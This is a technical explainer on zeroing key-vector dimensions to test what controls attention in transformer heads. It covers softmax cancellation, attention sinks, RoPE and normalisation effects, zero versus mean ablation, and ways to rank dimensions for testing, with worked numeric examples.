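# Zeroing dimensions of key vectors to test what controls attention in transformers

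## How a head turns queries and keys into attention

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, contain attention heads, which move information between the words of a text. For each word, a head computes a set of weights over that word and the ones before it, and these weights determine how much information comes from each. The head computes the weights by comparing two kinds of lists of numbers, a query for the word that receives the information and a key for each word that might supply it. Key-dimension ablation tests which parts of a key control where a head attends. The experimenter sets a few chosen numbers in the keys to zero, recomputes the attention, and checks whether the weights change more than they do after zeroing equally many numbers picked at random.

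### Tokens, the residual stream and heads

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), and an embedding table turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives, so at any depth a token's vector is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

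Designs differ in detail. In the Llama family of models, whose design many other open models follow, each block begins by rescaling the token's vector to a standard length, a step known as normalization. The attention block then hands the result to several heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies the rescaled vector $x_i$ of token $i$ by three matrices of learned weights:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

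These are the token's query, key and value. They are much shorter than the residual stream, often 64 or 128 numbers each. Roughly, the query describes what the head looks for when it processes token $i$, the key describes what other tokens' queries can match in token $i$, and the value holds what token $i$ passes on if they do match. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of which tokens to read from is separate from the choice of what to move. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head reads from, while values determine what it moves. An experimenter can therefore edit a head's keys to change where it attends without changing its values.

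### The score is a sum over dimensions

To decide how much token $i$ should attend to token $j$, the head takes the dot product of query $i$ with key $j$ and divides by the square root of $d$, the number of dimensions in each:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{r=1}^{d} q_{ir}\, k_{jr}$$

This formula for the attention score comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer. They added the division because vectors with many dimensions tend to produce large dot products. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d$.

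The sum is what makes key-dimension ablation possible at all. Dimension $r$ contributes one term, $q_{ir}k_{jr}/\sqrt{d}$, and no other dimension affects that term. Take a made-up head with four dimensions, the query (2, 1, −1, 0.5), and three tokens to choose from:

| Token | Key | Products, dimension by dimension | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 1, 2) | 6, 0, −1, 1 | 6 | 3 |
| B | (0, 2, −2, 0) | 0, 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 2 |
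| C | (1, −1, 1, 0) | 2, −1, −1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Token A's score comes from dimension 1, since its other products cancel. Token B's score comes entirely from dimensions 2 and 3. A number in a key affects the score only through its product with the query's number in the same dimension. Key A has a fairly large number in dimension 4, but the query's number there is small, so the product is only 1.

Scores aren't yet attention. The softmax function turns each query's row of scores into positive weights that sum to one:

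$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The weights for all queries together make up the attention pattern, and the head's output for token $i$ is the average of the value vectors under that token's weights. In the example, A, B and C receive about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. Raising only A's score from 3 to 4 increases A's weight to 86.7 per cent and reduces B's to 11.7 per cent, less than half its earlier value, even though B's key and score are unchanged. Adding the same amount to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. A score can therefore be split into contributions from each dimension, but the softmax prevents the weights from being split in the same way. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same limit when splitting scores into contributions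 from interpretable features of the query and key tokens. These contributions add up to the score, but the attention pattern also depends on how the scores at different positions compare.

Language models learn to predict the next token, so they must not have access to it in advance. A causal mask enforces this by adding minus infinity to the score of every later token before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, and every other token can attend to the first.

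So far each head has had its own keys, but most large models now save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. *HydraHead* (2026) describes it as the predominant choice. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) lists 28 query heads per layer sharing 4 sets of keys and values in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for text and images, and 32 sharing 8 in a model built on Llama 3. In the Qwen model, seven heads share each key vector. Each head multiplies a given number in that key by a different query number and adds the result to its own sum, so zeroing the number changes all seven sums. To edit the key for just one head, an experimenter first has to give that head its own copy.

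Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, makes scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, and *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of modern transformers. RoPE groups the $d$ dimensions of each query and key into $d/2$ pairs and rotates each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position $m$, pair $i$ turns by the angle $m\theta_i$, where $\theta_i = 10000^{-2(i-1)/d}$. Because queries and keys both rotate, position affects their dot product only through the difference between their positions. Rotation leaves their lengths unchanged. In a head with 128 dimensions, the fastest pair completes a full turn in just over six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000, which is one reason some coordinates may play a special role. *RoFormer* pairs neighbouring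 dimensions, but implementations commonly pair the first half of the vector with the second, as *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, so that dimension 1 of 128 rotates with dimension 65. The score is still a sum over dimensions after the rotation, but each rotated number combines two original ones, so "dimension 1 of the key" refers to a different quantity than it did before.

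### Sinks, massive activations and massive values

Most experiments on key dimensions concern a pattern in which many heads give a large share of their attention to a token with no evident relevance, usually the first one in the text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens attention sinks and attributed them to the softmax, which makes the weights sum to one. A head must therefore put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first tokens are visible to almost all the others. They measured the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a long book, where lower perplexity means better prediction. When the model could attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, perplexity was 5,158. When the book's first four tokens replaced the oldest four of those, it was 5.40. Using line breaks instead of the book's first four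 tokens gave 5.60, so the effect depends on their position and hardly on their meaning.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found sinks in small models as well as large ones, and even on random sequences of tokens. Their training experiments support the softmax explanation, because models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks when the researchers replaced softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one. In Llama 3 8B, they found that the sink's key is much shorter than the average key but gets high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. A key's length alone therefore doesn't show how important it is.

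This research describes two kinds of unusually large number whose names are easily confused. One kind, massive activations, occurs in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a number as a massive activation if its magnitude is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among the roughly 40,000 numbers in the residual stream of a short sentence. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. All of them were in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

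Massive values sit inside a head, in its queries and keys. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, define them dimension by dimension. For dimension $r$ of head $h$, they combine its entries at all tokens $t$ into one size,

$$M_{h,r} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t k_{t,h,r}^2},$$

and call the dimension massive if this exceeds five times the average size in that head. (The same formula serves for queries.) They found such dimensions in queries and keys but not in values, often at similar places in different heads. A massive activation, then, is one number at one token, and a massive value describes a dimension over the whole text.

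Dimension 1415 of the residual stream doesn't correspond to any single key dimension, because $W_K$ computes each number in a key from all the numbers in the residual stream. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment that closely resembles key-dimension ablation. It clamps the three most massive residual-stream dimensions of a model, clamps three random ones for comparison, and measures attention. But the edit affects everything that reads the residual stream, so the result can't isolate the effect of changing part of the key.

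A sink also does not require massive activations, though the two usually occur together. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied their design. Adding a second normalization at the end of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio, a measure of how many heads have a sink, fell only from 46.0 to 44.7 per cent.

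### From looking to intervening

An ablation removes or replaces part of a model's computation while the model runs, lets everything downstream continue from the altered state, and measures what changes. Zero ablation sets the part to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts. The 2024 study of massive activations used both and got different results. Zeroing the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B raised its perplexity to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five question sets from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their averages also did no harm, leaving accuracy at 68.94 per cent. The model's performance therefore depends on these activations being large, but not measurably on how they vary from text to text, which zero ablation alone could not have shown.

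An attention map, the usual picture of a head's weights, shows a pattern but not which terms in the sum produced it. Maps are also an uncertain guide to what a model relies on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which very different attention patterns led to the same predictions, and others in which removing the most attended tokens often changed little. A probe, a small classifier that learns to read some property off a vector, can find information that the head doesn't use. For instance, a probe might use dimension 7 to identify perfectly whether a key belongs to the first token. But if the queries are always zero in dimension 7, every product there is zero too, so that dimension has no effect on the scores. Zeroing dimension 7 of the keys would reveal this, because no score would change.

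Key-dimension ablations test claims of the form "these few key dimensions drive this pattern". For example, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) hypothesizes that a few dominant dimensions of the sink's key produce the sink, and reports that zeroing just the top one largely removes the pattern. "Drive" implies that the dimensions are both necessary and sufficient. They are necessary if zeroing only them removes the pattern, and sufficient if the pattern survives zeroing all the others. (Kadem and Zheng use "comprehensiveness" for roughly what is here called necessity.) Zeroing the top dimension of a sink's key tests whether that dimension is necessary, but not whether it could sustain the pattern alone.

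Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other. Suppose sixty dimensions each add a little to a token's score, and one more raises it above the next-highest score. That last dimension is necessary for the token to win, but it isn't sufficient alone. Or suppose two groups of dimensions each favour the same token strongly enough for it to win. Either group is sufficient and neither is necessary, so the token would still win if one group were zeroed, and that group would seem to have no effect. Kadem and Zheng warn about this kind of redundancy between whole heads, and Kamath and colleagues seem to have encountered it. To stop Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku from completing a repeated name, they had to suppress a feature on the key side of roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, suppressing the feature in fewer than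 half as many heads was enough. They hypothesise that heads in later layers had been compensating for the suppression.

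## What zeroing a key dimension changes

Setting $k_{jr}$, dimension $r$ of token $j$'s key, to zero removes one term from the score that query $i$ gives token $j$. That term is

$$c_{ijr} = \frac{q_{ir}\,k_{jr}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

and after the edit the score is $s'_{ij} = s_{ij} - c_{ijr}$. If the contribution was negative, the score goes up. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Dimensions Are Equal*, split scores in the same way to find which dimensions a cheaper approximation of attention has to get right. They do it after RoPE has rotated the queries and keys, because those are the numbers the head multiplies.

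The new weights follow from the old weights and the contributions removed:

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,e^{-c_{ijr}}}{\sum_l a_{il}\,e^{-c_{ilr}}}$$

The value of $c$ is zero for any token whose key the experimenter leaves unchanged. The denominator sums over all tokens, so the effect on one token also depends on the values of $c$ for the others.

### A large dimension can do nothing

Suppose every key holds the same number in dimension $r$. Zeroing that dimension in all of them takes the same amount off every score in a query's row, and since softmax responds only to differences between scores, the pattern stays exactly as it was. Take a head with four dimensions, the query (4, 2, 1, 1), and the keys A = (3, 1, 0, 2), B = (3, 0, 2, 0) and C = (3, −1, 0, 0):

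| Edit | Scores of A, B, C | Weights of A, B, C (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 7, 5 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 |
| Dimension 1 zeroed in all keys | 2, 1, −1 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 |
| Dimension 2 zeroed in all keys | 7, 7, 6 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| Dimension 1 zeroed in key A only | 2, 7, 5 | 0.006, 0.88, 0.12 |
| Dimension 1 zeroed in keys B and C only | 8, 1, −1 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.0001 |

Dimension 1 is by far the largest in the head, contributing 6 to each score, while the other three together contribute 2, 1 and −1. Zeroing it in every key lowers all the scores by 6, so the attention weights don't change. Dimension 2 contributes only 1, 0 and −1, but zeroing it lowers A's score to match B's, which stays the same because B's key already had a zero in that dimension.

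For two tokens $j$ and $l$, zeroing dimension $r$ in all keys changes the logarithm of the ratio of their weights by

$$\Delta \log \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{il}} = -\frac{q_{ir}\,(k_{jr} - k_{lr})}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Zeroing a key dimension changes the relative attention two tokens receive only if their keys differ in that dimension. The dimension therefore affects the attention pattern only to the extent that its value varies from token to token, however large it is on average.

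Trained models contain large dimensions that barely vary. In *SageAttention*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) found a few dimensions far larger than the rest in the keys of the image generator Unidiffuser and the video generator CogVideoX. Each key was mostly "a large bias shared by all tokens, plus a small token-wise signal". They wanted to store queries and keys as 8-bit integers, but the shared bias used up the integers' range. Rounding the raw vectors raised Unidiffuser's FID, an image-quality measure on which lower is better, from 163 to 267. Subtracting the average key from every key before rounding brought it back to 168. In exact arithmetic, this subtraction can't change the attention pattern. On a Llama model, it made almost no difference to perplexity (5.826 without it, 5.824 with it), so this is better evidence about the image and video models than about language models.

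Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tested the cancellation directly. Some models compute keys as $W_K x + b$, where $b$ is a learned bias shared by every token. If the constant cancels, changing $b$ should not affect the output. They replaced the key biases in models based on RoBERTa-large with random numbers between −5 and 5, and accuracy on a sentiment task stayed at 96.44 per cent. Doing the same to the query biases reduced accuracy to 70.07 per cent. Changing the key biases did alter the hidden states slightly, by up to about $10^{-4}$ in RoBERTa-base, which they attributed to rounding errors in the softmax. Zeroing a perfectly constant dimension should likewise leave small differences in the hidden states.

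The drop with random query biases shows that the cancellation applies only to keys. *SageBwd* (2026), which extends the 8-bit method to training, shows the same thing algebraically. A model can subtract the average key without any correction, but if it subtracts the average query, it has to add back that query's product with every key, which differs between tokens. So if every query has the same value in a dimension, that dimension raises or lowers each token's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the query, and zeroing it can change the attention pattern a great deal.

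The result also depends on softmax. *Sigmoid Attention as a Better Substrate for Learned KV Cache Eviction* (2026) studies heads that apply a sigmoid to each score separately, so the weights need not sum to one. In such a head, zeroing dimension 1 in all three of the example's keys would lower all three weights.

### One key or all keys

The last two rows of the table also zero dimension 1, with opposite results. Zeroing it only in key A lowers A's score by 6 and leaves B's and C's unchanged, so A's weight falls from 0.71 to about 0.006. Zeroing it only in B and C gives A nearly all the weight. "We zeroed dimension 1" could describe any of three experiments in the table, so a reader needs to know which keys the experimenter edited to interpret the result.

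Editing one key moves weight in a restricted way. If token $j$'s score falls by $c$, its new weight is

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,e^{-c}}{1 - a_{ij} + a_{ij}\,e^{-c}}$$

and every other token's weight grows by the same factor, $1/(1 - a_{ij} + a_{ij}e^{-c})$. In the example the factor is about 3.4. B and C both grow, and B still has 7.4 times as much weight as C. *ZeroTuning* (2025) describes the same behaviour in a method that rescales the first token's attention in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the proportions among all the other tokens stay fixed, and the shift is larger the more attention the first token had to begin with.

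A one-key edit can show that a token's own score depends on a number in its key, but not that the number sets the token apart from the others, since A, B and C all have a 3 in dimension 1. An all-key edit tests for that difference but reveals less about any particular token. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* edits only the sink token's key, so its result alone doesn't show whether the dimension is special to the sink or large in every key.

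Whether an edit changes every key or only the sink's key can affect a model's accuracy. In *Beyond the Sink Token*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) edited keys in models that answer questions about images. Their edit shrinks the part of a key that points along the sink's key. This changes a direction rather than a numbered dimension, but the algebra is the same. On five benchmarks, editing all visible keys raised the mean accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for editing the sink's key alone, with the strength of each edit tuned separately. Two other models also did better with the all-key edit, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about equally well with either. Editing only the sink's key moves attention from the sink to the other tokens in their existing proportions, while editing all keys can also change the order in which the image and question tokens rank.

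An experimenter can accidentally produce the case in the last row of the table. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), which compares ways of ablating whole components of a model, replaces a component's output at every position except the first, on the grounds that the output there doesn't depend on the text. This exception is harmless for many purposes, but applying it to key dimensions would exempt the token that is most often the sink. If a dimension is large in all keys, zeroing it in every key except the sink's could make the sink much stronger or much weaker, depending on the sign of the dimension's contribution, even though zeroing it in all keys would do nothing.

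### Editing the query instead

Zeroing dimension $r$ in all keys has exactly the same effect as zeroing it in the query. Write $P$ for the matrix that sets dimension $r$ to zero and leaves the rest alone. Then for every token $j$

$$q_i^\top (P k_j) = (P q_i)^\top k_j$$

since a product vanishes whichever of its two factors is zero. A one-key edit has no such counterpart, because a change to the query reaches every score in its row.

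Under grouped-query attention, zeroing a dimension of the query instead of the key is useful because it edits a single head without a separate copy of the shared keys. Zhu and colleagues point out that it also leaves the stored keys of earlier tokens unchanged and takes one operation per query rather than one per key. They obtained their reported results by editing temporary copies of the keys, and the two methods agree exactly only in real arithmetic.

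Some studies that mask query dimensions also show what zeroing key dimensions does. In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) trained masks over the query dimensions of three language models to find which ones their heads could do without. They then masked fixed blocks of query dimensions in the heads that attend most to the supplied documents, and asked questions whose answer was in one of twenty documents. With the dimensions ordered from fastest-rotating to slowest, masking the first 32 of 128 lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 54.1 to 53.4 per cent, while masking the last 32 lowered it to 15.2. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 58.7 to 56.5 per cent without the fast dimensions and to 0.6 without the slow ones. Zeroing the same dimensions in every key of those heads would give the same figures, apart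 from rounding.

### Zero or the mean

Zero and mean ablation change the score as follows, where $\mu_r$ is the dimension's average over many tokens of a dataset:

$$\text{zero: } \; s'_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{q_{ir}\,k_{jr}}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad\qquad \text{mean: } \; s'_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{q_{ir}\,(k_{jr} - \mu_r)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which ablates whole heads, splits a head's output into an average and a deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a key dimension is split the same way and edited in every key, the two ablations produce identical attention patterns, an equivalence that doesn't hold for head outputs. The two scores above differ by $q_{ir}\mu_r/\sqrt{d}$, which is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. Setting the dimension to any other constant in every key, such as 17, would produce the same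 attention pattern.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the usual objection to zero ablation, that zero is an arbitrary value for a model component. The objection doesn't apply when the edit sets a dimension to the same value in every key that enters the dot product, because any constant gives the same attention weights. The choice of value matters a lot when the edit changes only one key. Dimension 1 averages 3 over the three example keys, so mean ablation in key A leaves that key's weight at 0.71, while zero ablation cuts it to 0.006.

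Zeroing a key dimension is equivalent to replacing it with its average only if the same average is used at every position. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* computes a separate average for each position, over 20,000 samples. If this method were applied to key dimensions, the replacement value would vary from token to token and preserve any part of the dimension that depends on position. The difference between the two ablations would then measure how much of the attention pattern came from that positional part.

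### Before or after the rotation

*TriAttention* (2026) calls keys pre-RoPE before the rotation and post-RoPE after it, and an experimenter can zero a dimension of either. For a token at position $m$, a pair of dimensions $r$ and $u$ that turns by $\theta$ per token becomes

$$\tilde k_r = k_r \cos m\theta - k_u \sin m\theta, \qquad \tilde k_u = k_r \sin m\theta + k_u \cos m\theta$$

Zeroing $k_r$ before the rotation removes its contribution from both rotated values. Zeroing $\tilde k_r$ afterwards removes a mixture of the two original values that depends on the token's position. In the fastest pair, which turns by one radian per token, this removes $k_r$ at position 0 and almost exactly $k_u$ at position 11. Zeroing both members of a pair has the same effect before or after the rotation, because rotating (0, 0) gives (0, 0). Chiang and Yogatama's blocks of 32 dimensions, ordered by rotation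 speed, consist of whole pairs, so the order of zeroing and rotation doesn't affect their results.

A key component that is the same in every key after RoPE cancels in the softmax, but one that is the same only before RoPE may not. Suppose that $k_r$ is 3 in every key before RoPE, $k_u$ is zero, and the query has 4 in dimension $r$ and zero in dimension $u$. With $d = 4$, as in the earlier example, the pair contributes $6\cos(\Delta\theta)$ to the score of a token $\Delta$ positions back, where $\theta$ is the angle the pair turns per token. If $\theta$ is one radian, the contribution is 6 for the current token, 3.2 for the one before and −2.5 for the one before that, so removing it would greatly change the attention pattern. In slow pairs, the contribution nearly cancels. For the slowest pair of a 128-dimension head, it is still 5.96 at a distance of 1,000 tokens, and removing it would change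 the ratio of two weights by at most about 4 per cent over that range.

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for whole sequences. In a transformer without position encodings, every head spreads its attention evenly over a text of identical tokens. With RoPE, a head can still prefer some positions in that text. Key biases therefore aren't redundant in models with RoPE, and the proof by Namazifar and colleagues doesn't apply to them. This affects real systems. According to *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open models, Qwen2 has biases in its query, key and value projections, and Qwen3 dropped them.

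Two of the equivalences above also fail when keys are edited before RoPE rotates them. Zero and mean ablation then produce different attention patterns, because the rotation makes the constant mean's contribution to the score vary with distance. Zeroing a single dimension in all keys also no longer matches any single edit of the query, because the relative rotation of query and key depends on the distance between them. Editing after RoPE restores both equivalences. Zeroing both dimensions of each pair that RoPE rotates together also restores the second.

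### Before or after a normalisation

Qwen3 replaced the biases with QK-norm, a step that rescales each query and key to a standard size before the dot product. OLMo 2 uses it as well. The formula, as *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) gives it for vectors with $d$ dimensions, comes out for dimension $r$ as

$$\hat k_r = \frac{g_r\,k_r}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{u} k_u^2 + \epsilon}}$$

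where $g_r$ is a learned gain and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. *Sigmoid Attention as a Better Substrate for Learned KV Cache Eviction* applies this before RoPE, so a key passes through projection, normalisation, rotation and dot product in that order, and an experimenter can intervene after any of the first three.

Every dimension contributes to the denominator of the normalisation, so zeroing dimension $r$ before that step enlarges all the others. If dimension $r$ held a share $f$ of the key's squared length, the others grow by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-f}$ (ignoring $\epsilon$). Zeroing a dimension with 1 per cent of the squared length enlarges the others by half a per cent. Zeroing dimension 1 in the example keys multiplies the remaining numbers by 1.7 in A, 1.8 in B and 3.2 in C.

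Normalising the example keys, but not the query, with all gains set to 1 gives weights of 0.50, 0.34 and 0.16. Because the three keys had different lengths, dimension 1 is no longer constant, so zeroing it in all keys now has an effect. Zeroing it after normalisation lowers C's weight from 0.16 to 0.10, while zeroing it before lowers the weight to 0.015. Most of the larger fall occurs because normalisation then enlarges C's one remaining number, a −1 in dimension 2, and little of it reflects what dimension 1 contributed. This distortion is worst for the large dimensions that researchers tend to pick, and slight for most of the random dimensions they use for comparison.

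Zeroing a dimension of the query before the query is normalised causes a different distortion. Normalisation then scales up the remaining entries by a common factor, which widens the differences between attention scores and sharpens the attention pattern. So zeroing the dimension in the query has the same effect as zeroing it in the key only if the edit comes after both vectors are normalised.

Zeroing a key dimension in one head can also change the keys of other heads, depending on how the model normalises them. *SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes headwise QK-norm, which uses a separate factor for each head, from layerwise QK-norm, which uses one factor for the keys of all heads together. In a layerwise model, zeroing a large dimension before the normalisation rescales the keys of every other head in the layer, so any effect on the output combines changes in the head under study with changes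 in the others.

A similar problem arises one step earlier, in the normalisation that most transformers apply to the residual stream before the attention block. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) show in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* that this normalisation makes otherwise independent parts of a token's vector interfere, because it scales them all by the same factor. When they artificially changed the lengths of vectors by up to about 10 per cent in small models trained to do addition, a head that had focused on one token switched to another about 1 per cent of the time. Trained models may tolerate small rescalings well, but an edit that multiplies some numbers by three is far outside the range tested.

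It is easy to write code that applies an edit in the wrong place. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of zeroing whole heads on a copying task. One zeroed a head's output before the projection that mixes the heads, and the other zeroed the corresponding numbers after it, where they no longer belong to any one head. The two methods' estimates of each head's effect were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

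### Several dimensions and several layers

The effects of zeroing several dimensions add up in the scores but not in the weights. In the original example, without normalisation, zeroing dimension 1 of key A lowers A's weight by about 0.70, and zeroing dimension 4 alone lowers it by about 0.24. Zeroing both leaves A with a weight of 0.002, whereas adding the two reductions would give an impossible weight of −0.23.

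Zeroing one dimension can also understate its importance. Suppose a sink scores 10 points higher than its only competitor, and two dimensions each contribute 5 points of that lead. Zeroing either one in the sink's key lowers the sink's attention weight from 0.99995 to 0.993, which looks like no effect, but zeroing both lowers it to 0.5.

The effects of zeroing different dimensions add up on a logarithmic scale. Zeroing several dimensions in every key changes the log-ratio of any two tokens' attention weights by the sum of the changes from zeroing each dimension alone. Zeroing them in only one key lowers the log-odds of that token's attention weight $a$, $\log[a/(1-a)]$, by exactly the total contribution removed from its attention score.

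These formulas assume that the queries and the rest of the keys stay fixed, which is true only in the first edited layer. Zhu and colleagues tested how quickly the formulas lose accuracy after that by rescaling the sink-aligned part of a single token's key in every layer from the one where the sink appears to the last. In the first edited layer, predicted and measured attention weights differed by at most 0.000004. In later layers, the earlier edits had already changed the queries and the other keys. Across all edited layers, the correlation between predicted and measured changes in log attention was 0.91 to 0.97 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, depending on the strength and type of edit, and 0.56 to 0.87 in Gemma-3-4B.

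## Choosing which dimensions to test

Testing every combination of a head's key dimensions is impractical, since a head with 64 dimensions has about 7.6 million different sets of five. Researchers instead rank the dimensions by a measure that takes less compute, then test the highest-ranked ones. The four-dimensional head from the previous section is small enough to compare these rankings with the right answer. Its query is (4, 2, 1, 1), and its keys are A = (3, 1, 0, 2), B = (3, 0, 2, 0) and C = (3, −1, 0, 0).

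| Dimension | Key size | Key spread | Contribution score | Product spread | Gradient estimate | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.20 | 0 | 6.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.47 | +0.18 | +0.14 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.47 | −0.21 | −0.24 |

Key size is the square root of the sum of the squared key numbers, and key spread is their standard deviation. The contribution score averages the absolute contributions to the three attention scores, and product spread is the standard deviation of those contributions. The last two columns give the estimated and actual change in A's weight after zeroing the dimension in all keys. Dimension 1 has by far the largest key size and contribution score, but zeroing it doesn't change A's weight because it adds the same amount to all three attention scores.

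### Size

Ranking dimensions by key size is the simplest method because it needs only the keys. Xu, Jie and colleagues (2024) used it in *ThinK* to save memory by deleting the smallest key dimensions of Llama-3-8B. Their results therefore concern the bottom of the ranking, whereas an ablation test usually concerns the top. Deleting 40 per cent of the dimensions lowered the model's average on sixteen long-text tasks from 40.10 to 39.15 when they measured size by summing absolute values, and to 39.74 when they used the square root of summed squares. Most of the loss came from TREC, a question-classification task, where the score fell from 70.0 to 55.5 with the first measure and to 60.0 with the second.

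Key size leaves out the query, and ranking by query size has the reverse problem. As *Dual-QK* (2026) points out, a small query number can still multiply a large key number. Xu and colleagues therefore switched to a measure that uses both:

$$\lVert q_r k_r^\top \rVert_F = \lVert q_r \rVert\,\lVert k_r \rVert$$

Here $q_r$ lists dimension $r$'s values across all the queries, and $k_r$ lists its values across all the keys. Deleting the 40 per cent of dimensions that ranked lowest by this measure left the TREC score at 70.0.

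"Size" can also mean several things. *HiFA4* (2026) gives three figures for dimension 51 of the keys in Qwen3-8B's first layer: 104.5 for one head over 64 tokens of one text, about 155 for a single token, and 220.8 as the maximum over a larger collection of texts. A maximum may come from one unusual token, while Jin and colleagues' measure of massive values combines all the tokens in a text, so the two can rank dimensions differently.

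The problem in the table's first row is more serious, and large dimensions in language models do seem to have a substantial constant part. *MpFA* (2026) recorded queries and keys in a running service, from one head of each model over 256 tokens, and found large dimensions whose magnitudes stayed roughly constant across tokens. These dimensions may still affect attention, though. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) subtracts a fixed average from each key dimension and reports that spikes at particular tokens remain. We can't tell from key size alone how much of a dimension is constant and how much comes from spikes.

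### The contribution score

In *Not All Dimensions Are Equal*, Sun and colleagues rank dimensions by the average size of their contributions to the attention scores. If $c_{ijr}$ is the contribution $q_{ir}k_{jr}/\sqrt{d}$ from the previous section, computed after RoPE, the contribution score of dimension $r$ is

$$\chi_r = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{texts}}\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{j\le i}\,|c_{ijr}|\Big]$$

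The inner average is over all token pairs $(i, j)$ within a text for which the causal mask allows $i$ to attend to $j$, and the outer average weights all texts equally.

$\chi_r$ improves on key size because it is zero for any dimension the queries don't use. But it is still close to a measure of size. Without the causal mask, the inner average would exactly equal the average size of the query numbers times the average size of the key numbers, and with the mask this is approximately true. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, which is the information that matters most to the softmax. A dimension that adds 6 to every score gets the same $\chi_r$ as one that adds 6 to half the scores and subtracts 6 from the other half, though only the second affects the attention pattern.

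### Differences between keys

The obvious repair is to rank by how much a dimension varies from token to token. Key spread correctly puts dimension 1 last in the example, but it ranks dimensions 3 and 4 above dimension 2, because it again leaves out the query. Multiplying by the query gives the product spread:

$$D_r = \operatorname{mean}_i\!\left[\frac{|q_{ir}|}{\sqrt{d}}\;\operatorname{sd}_{j\le i}(k_{jr})\right]$$

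The product spread correctly ranks dimension 2 first. It also ranks dimensions 3 and 4 equally, although zeroing dimension 4 changes A's weight much more. The tie occurs because the product spread ignores how much attention each key receives. Dimension 4 raises the score of A, which receives 71 per cent of the attention, and dimension 3 raises the score of B, which receives 26 per cent.

That is a real drawback for studying attention sinks, since a sink is often one token among thousands. Suppose a dimension is 10 in the sink's key and 0 in 999 others. Its standard deviation is only 0.32, so an unremarkable dimension with a standard deviation of 1 ranks above it if the queries are equally large in both. For a sink, it makes more sense to rank by the dimension's contribution to the sink's lead over the other keys,

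$$\frac{q_{ir}\,(k_{\text{sink},r} - \bar{k}_r)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

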